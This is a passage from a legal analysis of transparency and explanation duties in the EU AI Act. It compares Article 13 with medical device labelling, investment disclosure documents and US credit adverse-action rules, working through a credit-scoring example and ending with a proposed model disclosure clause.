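The maker of the credit-scoring system has much less to go on. Suppose the bank's loan officers keep treating a score of 512 as a clear refusal when the company meant it as borderline. The bank complains that the system is not transparent enough, and the company replies that a properly trained officer would have understood the score. The first sentence of Article 13(1) does not specify whose understanding counts, how many misreadings are too many, or where the guidance should appear. The company therefore cannot tell whether it has to show the margin of error on the officer's screen. The second sentence links transparency to other obligations, which gives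 the company a purpose to work towards but no measure of how much transparency is enough.

The missing provider is a minor gap, because Article 16 names the provider. It may be hard to prescribe a form for a duty that covers everything from credit scores to medical scans. The lack of a test is more serious, because neither the company nor the authority can tell when the company has done enough.

The rest of Article 13, on the instructions for use, is much closer to product-safety law. In the European Commission's online edition, the list of required contents runs from the provider's contact details to the computing resources the system needs. The provider can work through the list, and an authority can check the result. Oddly, Article 13 has no rule on the language of the instructions, whereas the 2008 template and the toy rules both let the Member State determine it. The requirement that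 instructions be "comprehensible to deployers" presumably rules out sending a Portuguese bank a manual in Finnish, but it is less clear whether English would be enough.

### Naming a document or commanding a quality

The legislature had good reason to include the first sentence of Article 13(1) rather than rely on the instructions alone. A duty to supply a document is easier to follow and enforce, but a provider can meet it without helping anyone, for example by supplying a thorough manual with a system whose screen is misleading. A duty to make the system sufficiently transparent also covers the screen, and any other transparency failure that nobody thought to list.

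Product law uses open standards for the same reason. Under Article 5(2) of the European Union's toy rules, toys must not present a risk to health or safety when children use them as intended or in a foreseeable way. The European Parliament and Council made this approach the default in their 2008 template, under which product laws should state essential requirements "in terms of the results to be achieved" and leave the rest to standards. On that view, Article 13(1) of the AI Act is orthodox, because a deployer's ability to interpret the output is a result.

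Whether this works depends partly on how much the law settles before the standards bodies begin. The requirement that a toy be safe is open-ended, but the toy rules tie it to the abilities of the users and, where appropriate, their supervisors, with separate attention to children under 36 months. An annex adds particular safety requirements, so the general one mainly has to cover hazards that the annex missed. Article 13(1) of the AI Act does not describe the deployer, who might be a statistician or a new recruit at a bank branch. The accompanying list covers the contents of the instructions but does not specify what makes an output readable.

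Under recital 11 of the 2008 Decision, an open requirement should also be precise enough for someone to assess a product against it even if no standard exists or the manufacturer chooses not to follow one. A laboratory can test whether a doll's eyes come off by pulling on them, and people broadly agree that an eye a toddler can swallow is dangerous. The software company could run a comparable test by giving loan officers sample scores and asking what they would do. But there is no agreed pass mark, and 80% correct might be good or terrible depending on which mistakes the officers make.

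This matters more for the AI Act because its supporting standards are late. Even once they are published, following a standard on record-keeping would not protect the company in a dispute about transparency. A possible fallback is a common specification, a set of technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself. The toy rules already provide for such specifications, and the European Parliamentary Research Service considers it conceivable that the Commission will propose adding the power to adopt them to the template for product laws.

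Some of the questions left to the standards bodies involve fairness as well as engineering. The force a doll's eye must withstand is mostly a matter for engineers, but how well a loan officer should understand a score before refusing someone a loan is partly a question of fairness to the applicant, on which engineers have no special authority. Under the 2008 template, a Member State or the Commission can formally object to an inadequate standard, and the Commission can then restrict it or withdraw its legal effect. Consumers and people in the applicant's position have no right to object under this procedure.

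The phrase "easily understood" is vague, but it needs no standards body to define it. It applies to the language of the instructions, and each Member State has the legal power to determine which language or languages are acceptable, so a manufacturer can look up the answer. Nobody has a comparable power to decide when a credit score is easy enough to interpret.

The legislature can also write the detail into the law. The 2008 Decision allows this where it is needed for consumer protection, other public interests or clarity, as with the minimum letter size of 1.2 millimetres on toys. Adding a test to Article 13(1), or appointing someone to set one, would therefore fit how the EU regulates products. Choosing the test would be difficult, because there is no obvious measure for a credit score comparable to letter size.

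## Disclosure: labels, instructions and standard documents

Most of Article 13 of the AI Act is a list of what the instructions for use must contain, and much of the list has a long history in medical device law. The EU also borrowed the term "instructions for use" from medical device law, changing a few words of the definition. Investment law offers two other models: a short form with fixed headings, and a long list of numbered items backed by a general test of importance.

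### Medical devices in the EU

Suppose a company sells hospitals software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), software with a medical purpose is a medical device, so the company must normally supply a label and instructions for use. Article 2(13) defines a label as the "written, printed or graphic information" on a device or its packaging. Article 2(14) defines instructions for use as what the manufacturer tells the user about the device's purpose, proper use and the precautions to take.

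Article 10(11) and section 23 of Annex I, rather than the two definitions, set the standard the information must meet. This follows the EU's own advice to keep rules out of definitions. Section 23 lists 19 particulars for the label and 28 for the instructions, though many apply only to products such as implants or sterile equipment. The instructions for the fracture software would have to cover its intended purpose, patient groups and users, its performance, the remaining risks, any training users need, and the hardware and security it requires. They must also carry a date of issue or the identifier of the latest revision, which is easy to overlook but important for software that changes every few months.

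In Section 23, the EU requires instructions to be written in terms "readily understood by the intended user", in a medium and format suited to that person's technical knowledge, experience and training. The company must name the intended users in the same document, so an inspector knows whose understanding counts. Article 2(37) defines a user as an individual, either a healthcare professional or a lay person, so the company could not defend a confusing manual by showing that the hospital's IT department had understood it.

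The rules cover patients indirectly. Where relevant, the instructions must allow the user to brief the patient about warnings and limitations. This briefing is a form of disclosure and does not explain why the software marked her wrist.

Article 7 prohibits misleading claims about a device in its labelling, instructions and advertising, including misleading by failing to mention a likely risk. Article 13 of the AI Act has no equivalent prohibition. It requires correct instructions but does not cover sales brochures. Both laws do, however, count sales material when defining a product's intended purpose. If a brochure claimed that a credit-scoring system worked well for self-employed applicants, that use would become part of the system's intended purpose, and the provider would have to meet the Act's requirements for it.

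For implants and devices in class III, the highest of the four risk classes, Article 32 also requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance. The manufacturer must write it clearly for the user and, if relevant, the patient. It covers the device's purpose, risks and clinical evidence, the training users should have, and possible alternatives. A notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale, checks the summary and uploads it to Eudamed, the EU's device database.

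Fracture software would normally be in a lower class and need no summary. The duty to provide one may also shrink. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the present device rules, which the Commission reported had increased transparency but at "high and often disproportionate compliance costs". BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks the EU in its *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) to keep the summary for at least the devices that need one now.

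### Labels and labeling in the United States

The US Code defines a label as the written, printed or graphic matter on a product's immediate container, while "labeling" also includes matter that accompanies the product. According to *Device Labeling*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, "accompanying" is interpreted liberally and covers posters, brochures and instruction books, even if they reach the buyer separately. The guide quotes an appeal court's view that most advertising is labeling.

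The Supreme Court took a broad view of labeling in *Kordel v. United States* (1948), a case about a seller of health products who shipped some pamphlets separately from the products. The Court held that one thing accompanies another when it supplements or explains it, even if the two are not physically attached. By that reasoning, a web page that explains how to read a program's output could well be labeling.

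Section 502(f) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reproduced in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016), contains the main duty. Labeling must bear "adequate directions for use" and adequate warnings, and a device without them is misbranded and therefore illegal to sell. "Adequate" is as vague as "sufficiently transparent", but an FDA regulation, 21 CFR 801.5, defines adequate directions as those under which a layperson can use the device safely and for its intended purposes. Prescription devices are exempt if, among other conditions, their labeling gives licensed practitioners the information they need to use the devices safely.

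In both cases the FDA judges the directions by whether a specified kind of person could use them to do a specified thing. Article 13 of the AI Act specifies what the person must be able to do, but not what kind of person.

### What three device regulators mean by transparency

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly issued guiding principles for devices that use machine learning. The principles, published by the FDA as *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is "clearly communicated to relevant audiences". They define logic as information about how the device reached a result, or the basis for a decision, and explainability as the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand.

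The regulators treat logic and explainability as aspects of transparency. Distinguishing explainability from transparency as a whole is still useful, because a device can be transparent in most respects yet hard to explain. The maker of the fracture software could publish its error rates, the hospitals that supplied its training images and the patients it handles badly, yet be unable to say why the software marked a certain wrist. The regulators recommend providing the logic only when it is available and easily understood.

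They are more demanding about limitations. Good practice includes communicating known biases and failure modes, confidence intervals, and any patient groups the data represent poorly. Some of this could appear on the screen when it is relevant. For instance, if the company had trained the software only on data from adults, the software could display a warning whenever a radiographer loaded a child's X-ray.

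The principles come under six headings: who, why, what, where, when and how. These resemble the six drafting questions, but "who" means the audience, and no heading covers who owes the duty or how an authority decides whether it has been met. Voluntary principles can work without these details, but a legislature that copied the text into the AI Act would have to add both.

Later documents focus on putting the principles into practice. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software with an example model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Health Canada's February 2025 guidance on applications to sell machine learning devices also covers transparency. Both documents are guidance, so the distinction between transparency and explainability still has no statutory force in either country.

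### A three-page form for investors

EU investment law controls the form of disclosure more tightly than device law. Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014 requires a key information document for packaged investments sold to ordinary savers. These are products such as funds, or insurance policies with an investment element, whose return depends on assets that the saver does not buy directly. The document may fill no more than three sides of A4 paper, and its sections must follow a fixed order:

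1. What is this product?
2. What are the risks and what could I get in return?
3. What happens if the company is unable to pay out?
4. What are the costs?
5. How long should I hold it and can I take money out early?
6. How can I complain?
7. Other relevant information

The company that creates the product writes the document and publishes it on its website before savers can buy. The adviser or seller must give it to savers in good time before they are bound by a contract. More detailed rules prescribe a risk scale from 1 to 7 and a method for calculating costs. A saver choosing between two funds can compare the same line in each document.

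If a compulsory form contains a mistake, firms have to repeat it. Under the original rules, firms calculated future performance scenarios from recent returns. Because markets had been rising for years, some of the results looked far too good. In January 2018, within weeks of the document becoming mandatory, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said that firms worried about misleading figures could add an explanation. The EU changed the calculation method from 2023. The UK, which had kept the document after leaving the EU, has decided to replace it with a product summary that gives firms more freedom over layout.

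A standard form for AI could go wrong in the same way if it required the wrong measure of accuracy. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays show a fracture, software that never marks one is useless but 95% accurate. A form that required only overall accuracy would make this software look excellent. The form would need to include at least the share of fractures that the software misses and the share of healthy bones that it marks by mistake.

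### Company reports, item by item

US securities law allows much longer documents. Regulation S-K, a set of disclosure rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is divided into numbered items, and the SEC's forms list the items a company must answer. Item 101 covers the business, Item 103 legal proceedings, Item 105 the main risks, and Item 303 management's account of the results, including known trends that are likely to affect them. An annual report can run to hundreds of pages, but a reader interested in lawsuits can look under the same item in every company's report.

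Lists of risks tend to fill up with boilerplate. In 2020 the SEC amended Item 105 to require companies to put any risks common to all businesses at the end of the risk section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". A company whose risk section exceeds 15 pages must also provide a summary of no more than two pages. AI providers will also be tempted to use boilerplate, such as "The system may make errors". This is true of every system on the market, so a bank learns nothing from it about the one it is buying.

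The SEC also requires companies to add any material information needed to keep their answers from being misleading. Under the usual test, which the Supreme Court set out in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The test is imprecise but objective, so a company cannot justify omitting a fact simply by saying that it thought the fact unimportant.

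A list of required disclosures protects people less if they cannot enforce it. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, but did not discuss how a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel might affect demand. When it later announced that less of its storage capacity was under contract, its shares fell about 41%. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors could not sue under the relevant anti-fraud rule for pure silence, even about something that Item 303 required the company to disclose. They had to point to a statement that the omission had made misleading. The SEC can still act against such omissions.

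### The definition that the AI Act borrowed

The AI Act has already taken one disclosure definition from product-safety law. The table compares the wording in the device regulation, from the European Union's consolidated text of January 2026, with the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. That page marks the 2026 amendments and shows none to this definition.

| Medical devices, Article 2(14) | AI Act, Article 3(15) | Change |
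|---|---|---|
| "the information provided by the manufacturer" | "the information provided by the provider" | The AI Act's own term for the company responsible |
| "to inform the user of" | "to inform the deployer of, in particular," | A different recipient, and an open-ended list of subjects |
| "a device's intended purpose and proper use" | "an AI system's intended purpose and proper use" | Only the product |
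| "and of any precautions to be taken" | No equivalent | Dropped |

The missing precautions probably make little difference, because "in particular" leaves room for them and Article 13(3) separately requires information about risks, human oversight and maintenance. But the device wording concerns what the user should do, while Article 13(3)(b)(iii) requires the provider to describe circumstances that may lead to risks. A provider could describe those circumstances accurately without saying how to avoid the risks. For example, it could warn that scores are unreliable for people who have recently changed jobs, without telling the bank whether to ignore the score, ask for payslips or reject the application.

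Replacing the user with the deployer matters more. In device law, the information is for the person who operates the device. Under the AI Act, a software company could do what the definition describes by giving excellent instructions to a bank's procurement department, even if no loan officer ever saw them.

The Commission's 2021 proposal had a longer definition of "intended purpose", which included the geographical, behavioural or functional setting for which the provider intended the system. The legislature shortened the definition but removed little of substance, because the final text covers the context and conditions of use.

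Importing the term worked because it names a kind of document that AI providers already supply. But the device definition depended on related definitions, particularly that of "user", and the legislature did not import those.

### The contents list in Article 13

Article 13(2) requires the information in the instructions to be concise, complete, correct and clear, as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Conciseness and completeness conflict. The investor's form resolves this conflict with a page limit, and the SEC does so with a short summary before a long risk section. Article 13 requires both qualities in one document without ranking them.

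Under the same paragraph, the instructions must "accompany" the system. A bank might therefore see them only after signing the contract, and learn only then that the system does badly with the self-employed. The device rules have the same weakness, since they require instructions to come with the device. The three regulators noted in their 2024 principles that buyers may need detailed information when deciding whether to acquire a device.

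The next table compares the contents list, as it stands in the European Commission's online edition, with the nearest entries in the device rules.

| AI Act, Article 13(3) | Nearest entry for devices, Annex I section 23.4 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Identity and contact details of the provider | Name and address of the manufacturer | Very little |
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Intended purpose, with patient groups, intended users and reasons not to use the device | The device entry is more specific |
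| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | Performance characteristics; claimed accuracy if the device measures something | The AI Act asks for the metrics and the tested level |
| (b)(iii) Circumstances that may lead to risks, including foreseeable misuse | Remaining risks, warnings and measures to take | The AI Act adds fundamental rights but omits the measures |
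| (b)(iv) Features that help to explain output, where applicable | None | New |
| (b)(v) Performance for specific persons or groups, when appropriate | Patient groups, without separate results | The AI Act goes further, if the entry applies |
| (b)(vi) Input data specifications and relevant facts about training and test data, when appropriate | None | New |
| (b)(vii) Information for interpreting output, where applicable | Specifications needed for appropriate use | The AI Act mentions interpretation |
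| (c) Changes planned in advance, if any | Date and identifier of the latest revision | The AI Act looks ahead, the device rules record what has happened |
| (d) Human oversight measures | Special training or qualifications | The device entry concerns the person, the AI entry mostly the system |
| (e) Computing resources, lifetime, maintenance and updates | Maintenance, and minimum hardware, network and security requirements | Very little |
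| (f) How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | None | New |

The AI Act requires more disclosure about the system than about the people who use it. Its list covers test results, data and logs, but it does not require the provider to name the intended users or state what training they need. It also does not require a version number, so a loan officer with two sets of instructions might not know which one describes the software she is using.

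Points (b)(v) and (b)(vi) require the provider to give information about particular groups and about data only "when appropriate", and Article 13 does not specify who decides when that is. Suppose the software company knows that its system wrongly rates 9% of salaried applicants as bad risks but 21% of the self-employed. It might argue that a breakdown by group was not appropriate because the system is for applicants in general. The securities test would give a clearer answer, because a reasonable bank would almost certainly consider the difference important, so the company would have to disclose it.

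Schnurr would sort the required information into three categories: what the system can and cannot do, what might go wrong, and what helps people interpret its output. He suggests basing the instructions on model cards, with additions on risks and on how the wider system processes the model's results. As with the choice of model, he would leave the details to guidance for each area of risk. He also wants providers to keep updating the instructions with feedback from deployers. Article 13 has no rule on updating, whereas the device rules require a manufacturer with a website to keep the safety and performance information on it up to date.

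### What manufacturers publish

Several research teams have checked how much the public can find out about medical AI already on sale. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr and colleagues examined 14 CE-marked radiology products, all in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. They searched company websites, scientific publications and Eudamed for answers to 55 questions about each product's development, testing, ethics and limitations. Each answer scored 1 if fully available, 0.5 if partly available and 0 if missing. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, equivalent to full answers to 16 of the 55 questions. Information about training data was often missing, as were warnings about use with different populations or in different medical settings.

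The US results are no better. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 kinds of information, such as data sources and performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure. Scores were only 0.88 points higher after 2021, when the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published their general principles for machine learning in devices. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues found that 3.6% of the summaries for 692 devices reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the validation studies, and fewer than one in five reported their ages.

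Published evidence has improved more. Antonissen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found peer-reviewed evidence for 114 of 173 CE-marked products (66%), compared with 36 of 100 in a survey of the market in 2020. The stricter EU device rules took effect in between and may have contributed, but the market was also maturing, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the maturing market.

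The scores in these studies are weaker evidence about disclosure duties than they appear to be. The studies measured what the public could find, while instructions for use go to buyers and may contain much more. Their questions also covered more than the law requires. Section 23 does not mention training data, and class IIb products do not need a public summary unless they are implants, so a company could score badly while fully complying with the law. The US summaries have their own prescribed content, which mostly compares a device with one already on the market.

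The audits give a fair idea of what companies disclose voluntarily. Where no rule specifically required information about training data or performance in different groups, most companies did not publish it, and scores rose by less than one point out of 17 after voluntary principles were introduced. This is a reason to worry about the words "when appropriate" in Article 13, which apply to the same two subjects. The audits do not establish that a firm duty would produce good information. Testing that would require comparing the instructions buyers receive before and after the AI Act's rules apply.

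### A model disclosure clause

A clause for high-risk systems could combine the device instructions with the investor's short form and the securities test of importance:

1. The provider of a high-risk AI system shall draw up instructions for use and a summary of them. It shall supply both to the deployer in good time before the deployer signs a contract for the system or, if there is no contract, before first use.
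2. The deployer shall give both documents to everyone who uses the system on its behalf.
3. The instructions shall contain the information listed in Article 13(3), the intended users and the training they need, the uses for which the system is unsuitable, the precautions to take, and the version and date. If the provider omits an item, the instructions shall state the reason.
4. The provider shall add any other fact that a reasonable deployer would be likely to consider important in deciding whether or how to use the system.
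5. The summary shall fill no more than three pages and answer these questions in this order: What is the system for, and who should use it? When is it unsuitable? How often is it wrong, and about whom? What does the output mean? What should the user check? What has changed since the last version?
6. Both documents shall be in a language that the Member State determines and in terms that the intended users readily understand.
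7. The provider shall correct both documents without undue delay when they become inaccurate, and send the new versions to deployers.
8. The authority shall assess whether every required item is present or its absence justified, whether the contents agree with the technical documentation, and whether the provider has omitted an important fact.

To answer the third question in the summary, the credit-scoring company would have to print the 9% and 21% figures where the bank could read them before buying. Under paragraph 2, the loan officer would receive them too.

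| Drafting question | Answer in the clause | Main source | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | The provider, with a duty on the deployer to pass the documents on | Devices and packaged investments | Good |
| To whom? | The deployer and the people who use the system | Device definition of "user" | Good |
| About what? | A list, plus other important facts | Article 13(3), section 23 and Regulation S-K | Good for the list, less certain for the other facts |
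| When? | Before the contract or first use, and after changes | Packaged investments | Good |
| In what form? | Instructions and a three-page summary | Devices and packaged investments | Fair, because one set of headings has to suit very different systems |
| How is it judged? | By the presence, accuracy and importance of the information | Devices and Regulation S-K | Fair |

The device provisions fit best because they already deal with a company that sells a technical product to an organisation whose staff use it on other people, and because the AI Act has adopted their central term. Restoring the references to precautions and the individual user would take only a few words.

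The securities test would be harder to adapt to the AI Act. Judges and the SEC have spent decades working out what a reasonable investor considers important, and nobody has done the same for a reasonable deployer, so early disputes would be unpredictable, especially for small providers. The clause would also fit poorly with the 2026 amendment, which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), simplified documentation duties for smaller companies. A three-page summary would add modestly to those duties.

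The short form suits savers because they choose the product, and a bank choosing a scoring system is in much the same position. But a loan applicant would get little benefit from comparing systems, because she does not choose the one that scores her. The short form would also get less checking than the public summary of a class III device, which a notified body reviews before publication. Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system normally carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outsider would have to read the three pages before the bank relied on them.

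## Explanation: reasons for a particular decision

A three-page summary could show a bank how often a scoring system is wrong, but it would not explain why the bank turned down a particular applicant. US lenders have had to give rejected applicants reasons since the 1970s, when Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Of the laws compared here, ECOA has the most precisely drafted explanation duty.

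### Specific and principal reasons

Regulation B sets out the details in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes with its official commentary. A lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either give her a statement of specific reasons or tell her she can ask for one. In the second case, she has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

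The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. A letter that said only "your score of 512 was too low" would break the rule. The reasons given must also be the principal ones. Regulation B sets no number, but the CFPB comments that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if it seems odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

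Under Regulation B, the reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The regulation therefore requires what the ISO/IEC draft calls a rationale, and a justification that played no part in the decision is not enough.

The duty also covers decisions that people make without a model. If a loan officer relies on her own judgement, the reasons must come from the parts of the file she actually reviewed. If the score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both. Nannini cites the philosophers Jongepier and Keymolen, who argue more generally that people should be able to expect the same standard of reasons from a human decision-maker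 as from an algorithm.

Regulation B requires less detail. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". This does little harm when the factor is missed payments. But one of the sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists "type of occupation" as a reason, which leaves applicants to guess why their occupation counted against them.

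A lender satisfies the duty to give reasons if it uses the sample forms properly, but it cannot just tick the nearest reason on the list. If it considers only references from banks, it must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would suggest that a reference from a finance company might have helped.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates credit reports and scores, defines "key factors" in the U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers*. They are all the relevant elements or reasons that lowered a particular person's credit score, "listed in the order of their importance" according to their effect on the score. The list may contain at most four factors, plus the number of recent credit enquiries if that also lowered the score.

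Regulation B requires a lender to give reasons for its decision, whereas key factors explain the applicant's credit score. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports* requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to disclose the score it used, and the sample letters also leave space for the key factors. But the CFPB comments that listing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons. For example, a credit agency might have lowered an applicant's score because of her short credit history, while the bank refused her because the loan was too large for her income.

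### One applicant, two sets of reasons

A bank that uses a points-based scorecard gives an applicant points for facts about her and refuses her if her total is below a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 540 and the applicant scores 512. Everyone starts with 300 points, and the rest come from five factors.

The official commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and selects the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can be for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or for all applicants. The figures below are illustrative.

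| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 45 | 60 | 15 | 68 | 23 |
| Share of card limit in use | 30 | 38 | 8 | 64 | 34 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 52 | 12 | 50 | 10 |
| Debt relative to income | 52 | 49 | −3 | 54 | 2 |
| Time with the bank | 45 | 45 | 0 | 44 | −1 |
| Total, including 300 starting points | 512 | 544 | 32 | 580 | 68 |

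If the bank gives two reasons and compares her with people who narrowly passed, it will name missed payments and time in her job. If it compares her with all applicants, it will name her card balance and missed payments. In this example, people who narrowly pass also tend to have heavily used cards, so her card balance sets her apart from applicants in general but not from them.

The bank could lawfully send either letter, but the two letters would lead her to do different things. She cannot undo last year's missed payments, and she can only wait to build up time in her job. She might be able to pay down the card in a few months. If that raised her card points to the average of all applicants, she would score 546 and pass. If she instead matched applicants who narrowly passed on both missed payments and time in her job, she would score 539 and fail by one point.

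A letter with three reasons would list the same three factors under either method, so a longer list reduces the problem. But Regulation B does not require the lender to rank them, so the applicant would not know which mattered most. The example shows that the meaning of "principal reason" depends on the comparison chosen, but it does not show how often the two methods differ in practice. With some other figures, they would agree even on the top two reasons.

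### Reasons for a company's results

US securities law specifies in advance that companies must explain their results by comparison with their own earlier ones. Item 303 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe, in both numbers and words, the underlying reasons for material changes from one period to the next.

The rule also covers changes that cancel out. If a company's sales stay at $500 million because higher prices added $40 million and lost customers took away $40 million, the company must still explain both changes if they are material. When revenue changes materially, it must also describe to what extent the change came from prices, volumes or new products.

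Much of this would not transfer to a loan refusal. The company owes its explanation to investors in general, and managers have wide discretion over how to present it. An investor who dislikes the explanation can sell the shares, whereas a loan applicant may be unable to borrow elsewhere. But the fixed comparison would transfer well, or at least a weaker version would, in which the lender chooses the comparison but must tell the applicant what it is.

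### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The reasons are easy to find on a scorecard because the score is a sum. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, and there may be no column of points to compare. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The legal blog Financial Services Perspectives quotes a passage in which the bureau wrote that ECOA does not permit technology that prevents a lender from giving "specific and accurate reasons". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) then addressed the proper use of the sample forms.

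Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, reports in its *Consumer Financial Protection Act* that the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, mainly because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance. In its notice, the bureau did not dispute the content of any of the documents.

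The underlying duty to state reasons still applies. In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B, but the changes that the CFPB (2026) lists concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, not the statement of reasons. They took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the NCLC. The circular can no longer be cited as current policy against a lender with an inscrutable model, but the lender must still comply with the regulation, which has no exception for complexity.

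One of the changes makes the reasons less useful. The bureau now holds that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. If "type of occupation" mostly excluded women, a letter naming it would be a weaker lead for a claim under the Act than it once was.

### Whether explanation tools find the right reasons

Lenders with complex models usually have to get their reasons from a post-hoc tool. One of the best known is SHAP, which divides a model's output among the facts that went into it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, set out when its results mean what people expect. It works best on additive models, which are sums of separate effects, and a scorecard is one. For such a model, the SHAP value of factor j is:

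φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the reference group

Here fⱼ(xⱼ) is the number of points the applicant gets for that factor. If the reference group is all applicants, SHAP gives −34 for her card and −23 for missed payments, which are the shortfalls in the table with the sign reversed. If the reference group is people who narrowly passed, it gives −8 and −15. Both calculations are correct, but they lead to different letters.

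SHAP's additivity also matters when factors interact. Suppose another model deducts 40 points from people who are both self-employed and less than two years into their current work, but nothing for either fact alone. It also deducts 30 points for missed payments. For an applicant with all three characteristics, compared with someone who has none, SHAP would attribute 20 points each to self-employment and short tenure, so missed payments would rank first with 30. Yet she would gain 40 points by reaching the two-year mark, more than she would from a clean payment record. Any model with interactions can give one factor the largest attribution when changing another would raise the score more.

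The best-known practical test was run by FinRegLab, a US research organisation, with researchers at Stanford. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) tested commercial and open-source tools on consumer credit models. Some tools could reliably identify the factors behind a refusal, but quality varied, and no tool was best at everything. The results show that at least some complex credit models can be explained, but a bank cannot assume that its own tool explains them reliably.

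An explanation that describes the model accurately may still not help the applicant. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she would get it with a balance of $14,000. She takes a better-paid job, saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. By then her age and income have changed too, and the model may refuse her again. She assumed that the advice would hold while she followed it and that saving more than the target could not hurt, but neither assumption is safe with a complex model.

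Their remedy is an "explanation card", which adds the conditions under which the advice holds. They built one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice to an applicant without savings is to save 100 Deutschmarks, which will work as long as she does not open a checking account. It also includes a warning that a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the result. The card is useful here because few people would guess that opening a checking account could lose them a loan.

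The evidence for the cards is limited to mathematical results and worked examples. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether applicants would understand the cards. A decision tree is also a simple model, and post-hoc explanations, which are known to be unstable, are less stable for complex models. Bordt and colleagues warned that such explanations fail when the giver and the recipient have opposing interests, as may well be the case when a bank defends a refusal.

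### EU credit law

Directive (EU) 2023/2225, the EU's new consumer credit law, has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. It divides information between separate articles in a way that the AI Act does not.

| Article | What the lender provides | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard information about the loan, before the contract | Disclosure |
| 12 | "Adequate explanations" of the proposed contract and its effects, including what happens if the borrower does not pay | Disclosure, adapted to the borrower |
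| 18 | On request, a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involved automated processing | Explanation |

The directive uses "explanation" for two different things. The explanations in Article 12 help someone decide whether to take a loan, and a lender can provide them without giving a reason for any decision of its own. Only Article 18 would help the refused applicant. It entitles her to an explanation that covers the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Using one word for both goes against the EU's own drafting advice, but it causes little confusion because each article specifies what the lender has to explain. Copying the phrase "adequate explanations" from Article 12 into the AI Act would import the wrong duty, since that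 article doesn't require reasons for a decision.

The EU's 2014 mortgage directive also has separate articles on standard information and adequate explanations, but gives a refused applicant much less. The lender must tell her that it has refused her and whether the decision relied on automated processing. If a database search led to the refusal, the lender must also give her the result. The directive gives her no right to the reasons behind a score.

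### Why a formula is not an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years scholars disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. As Nannini recounts, Selbst and Powles thought it did, while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought it gave only a right to general information about how a system works.

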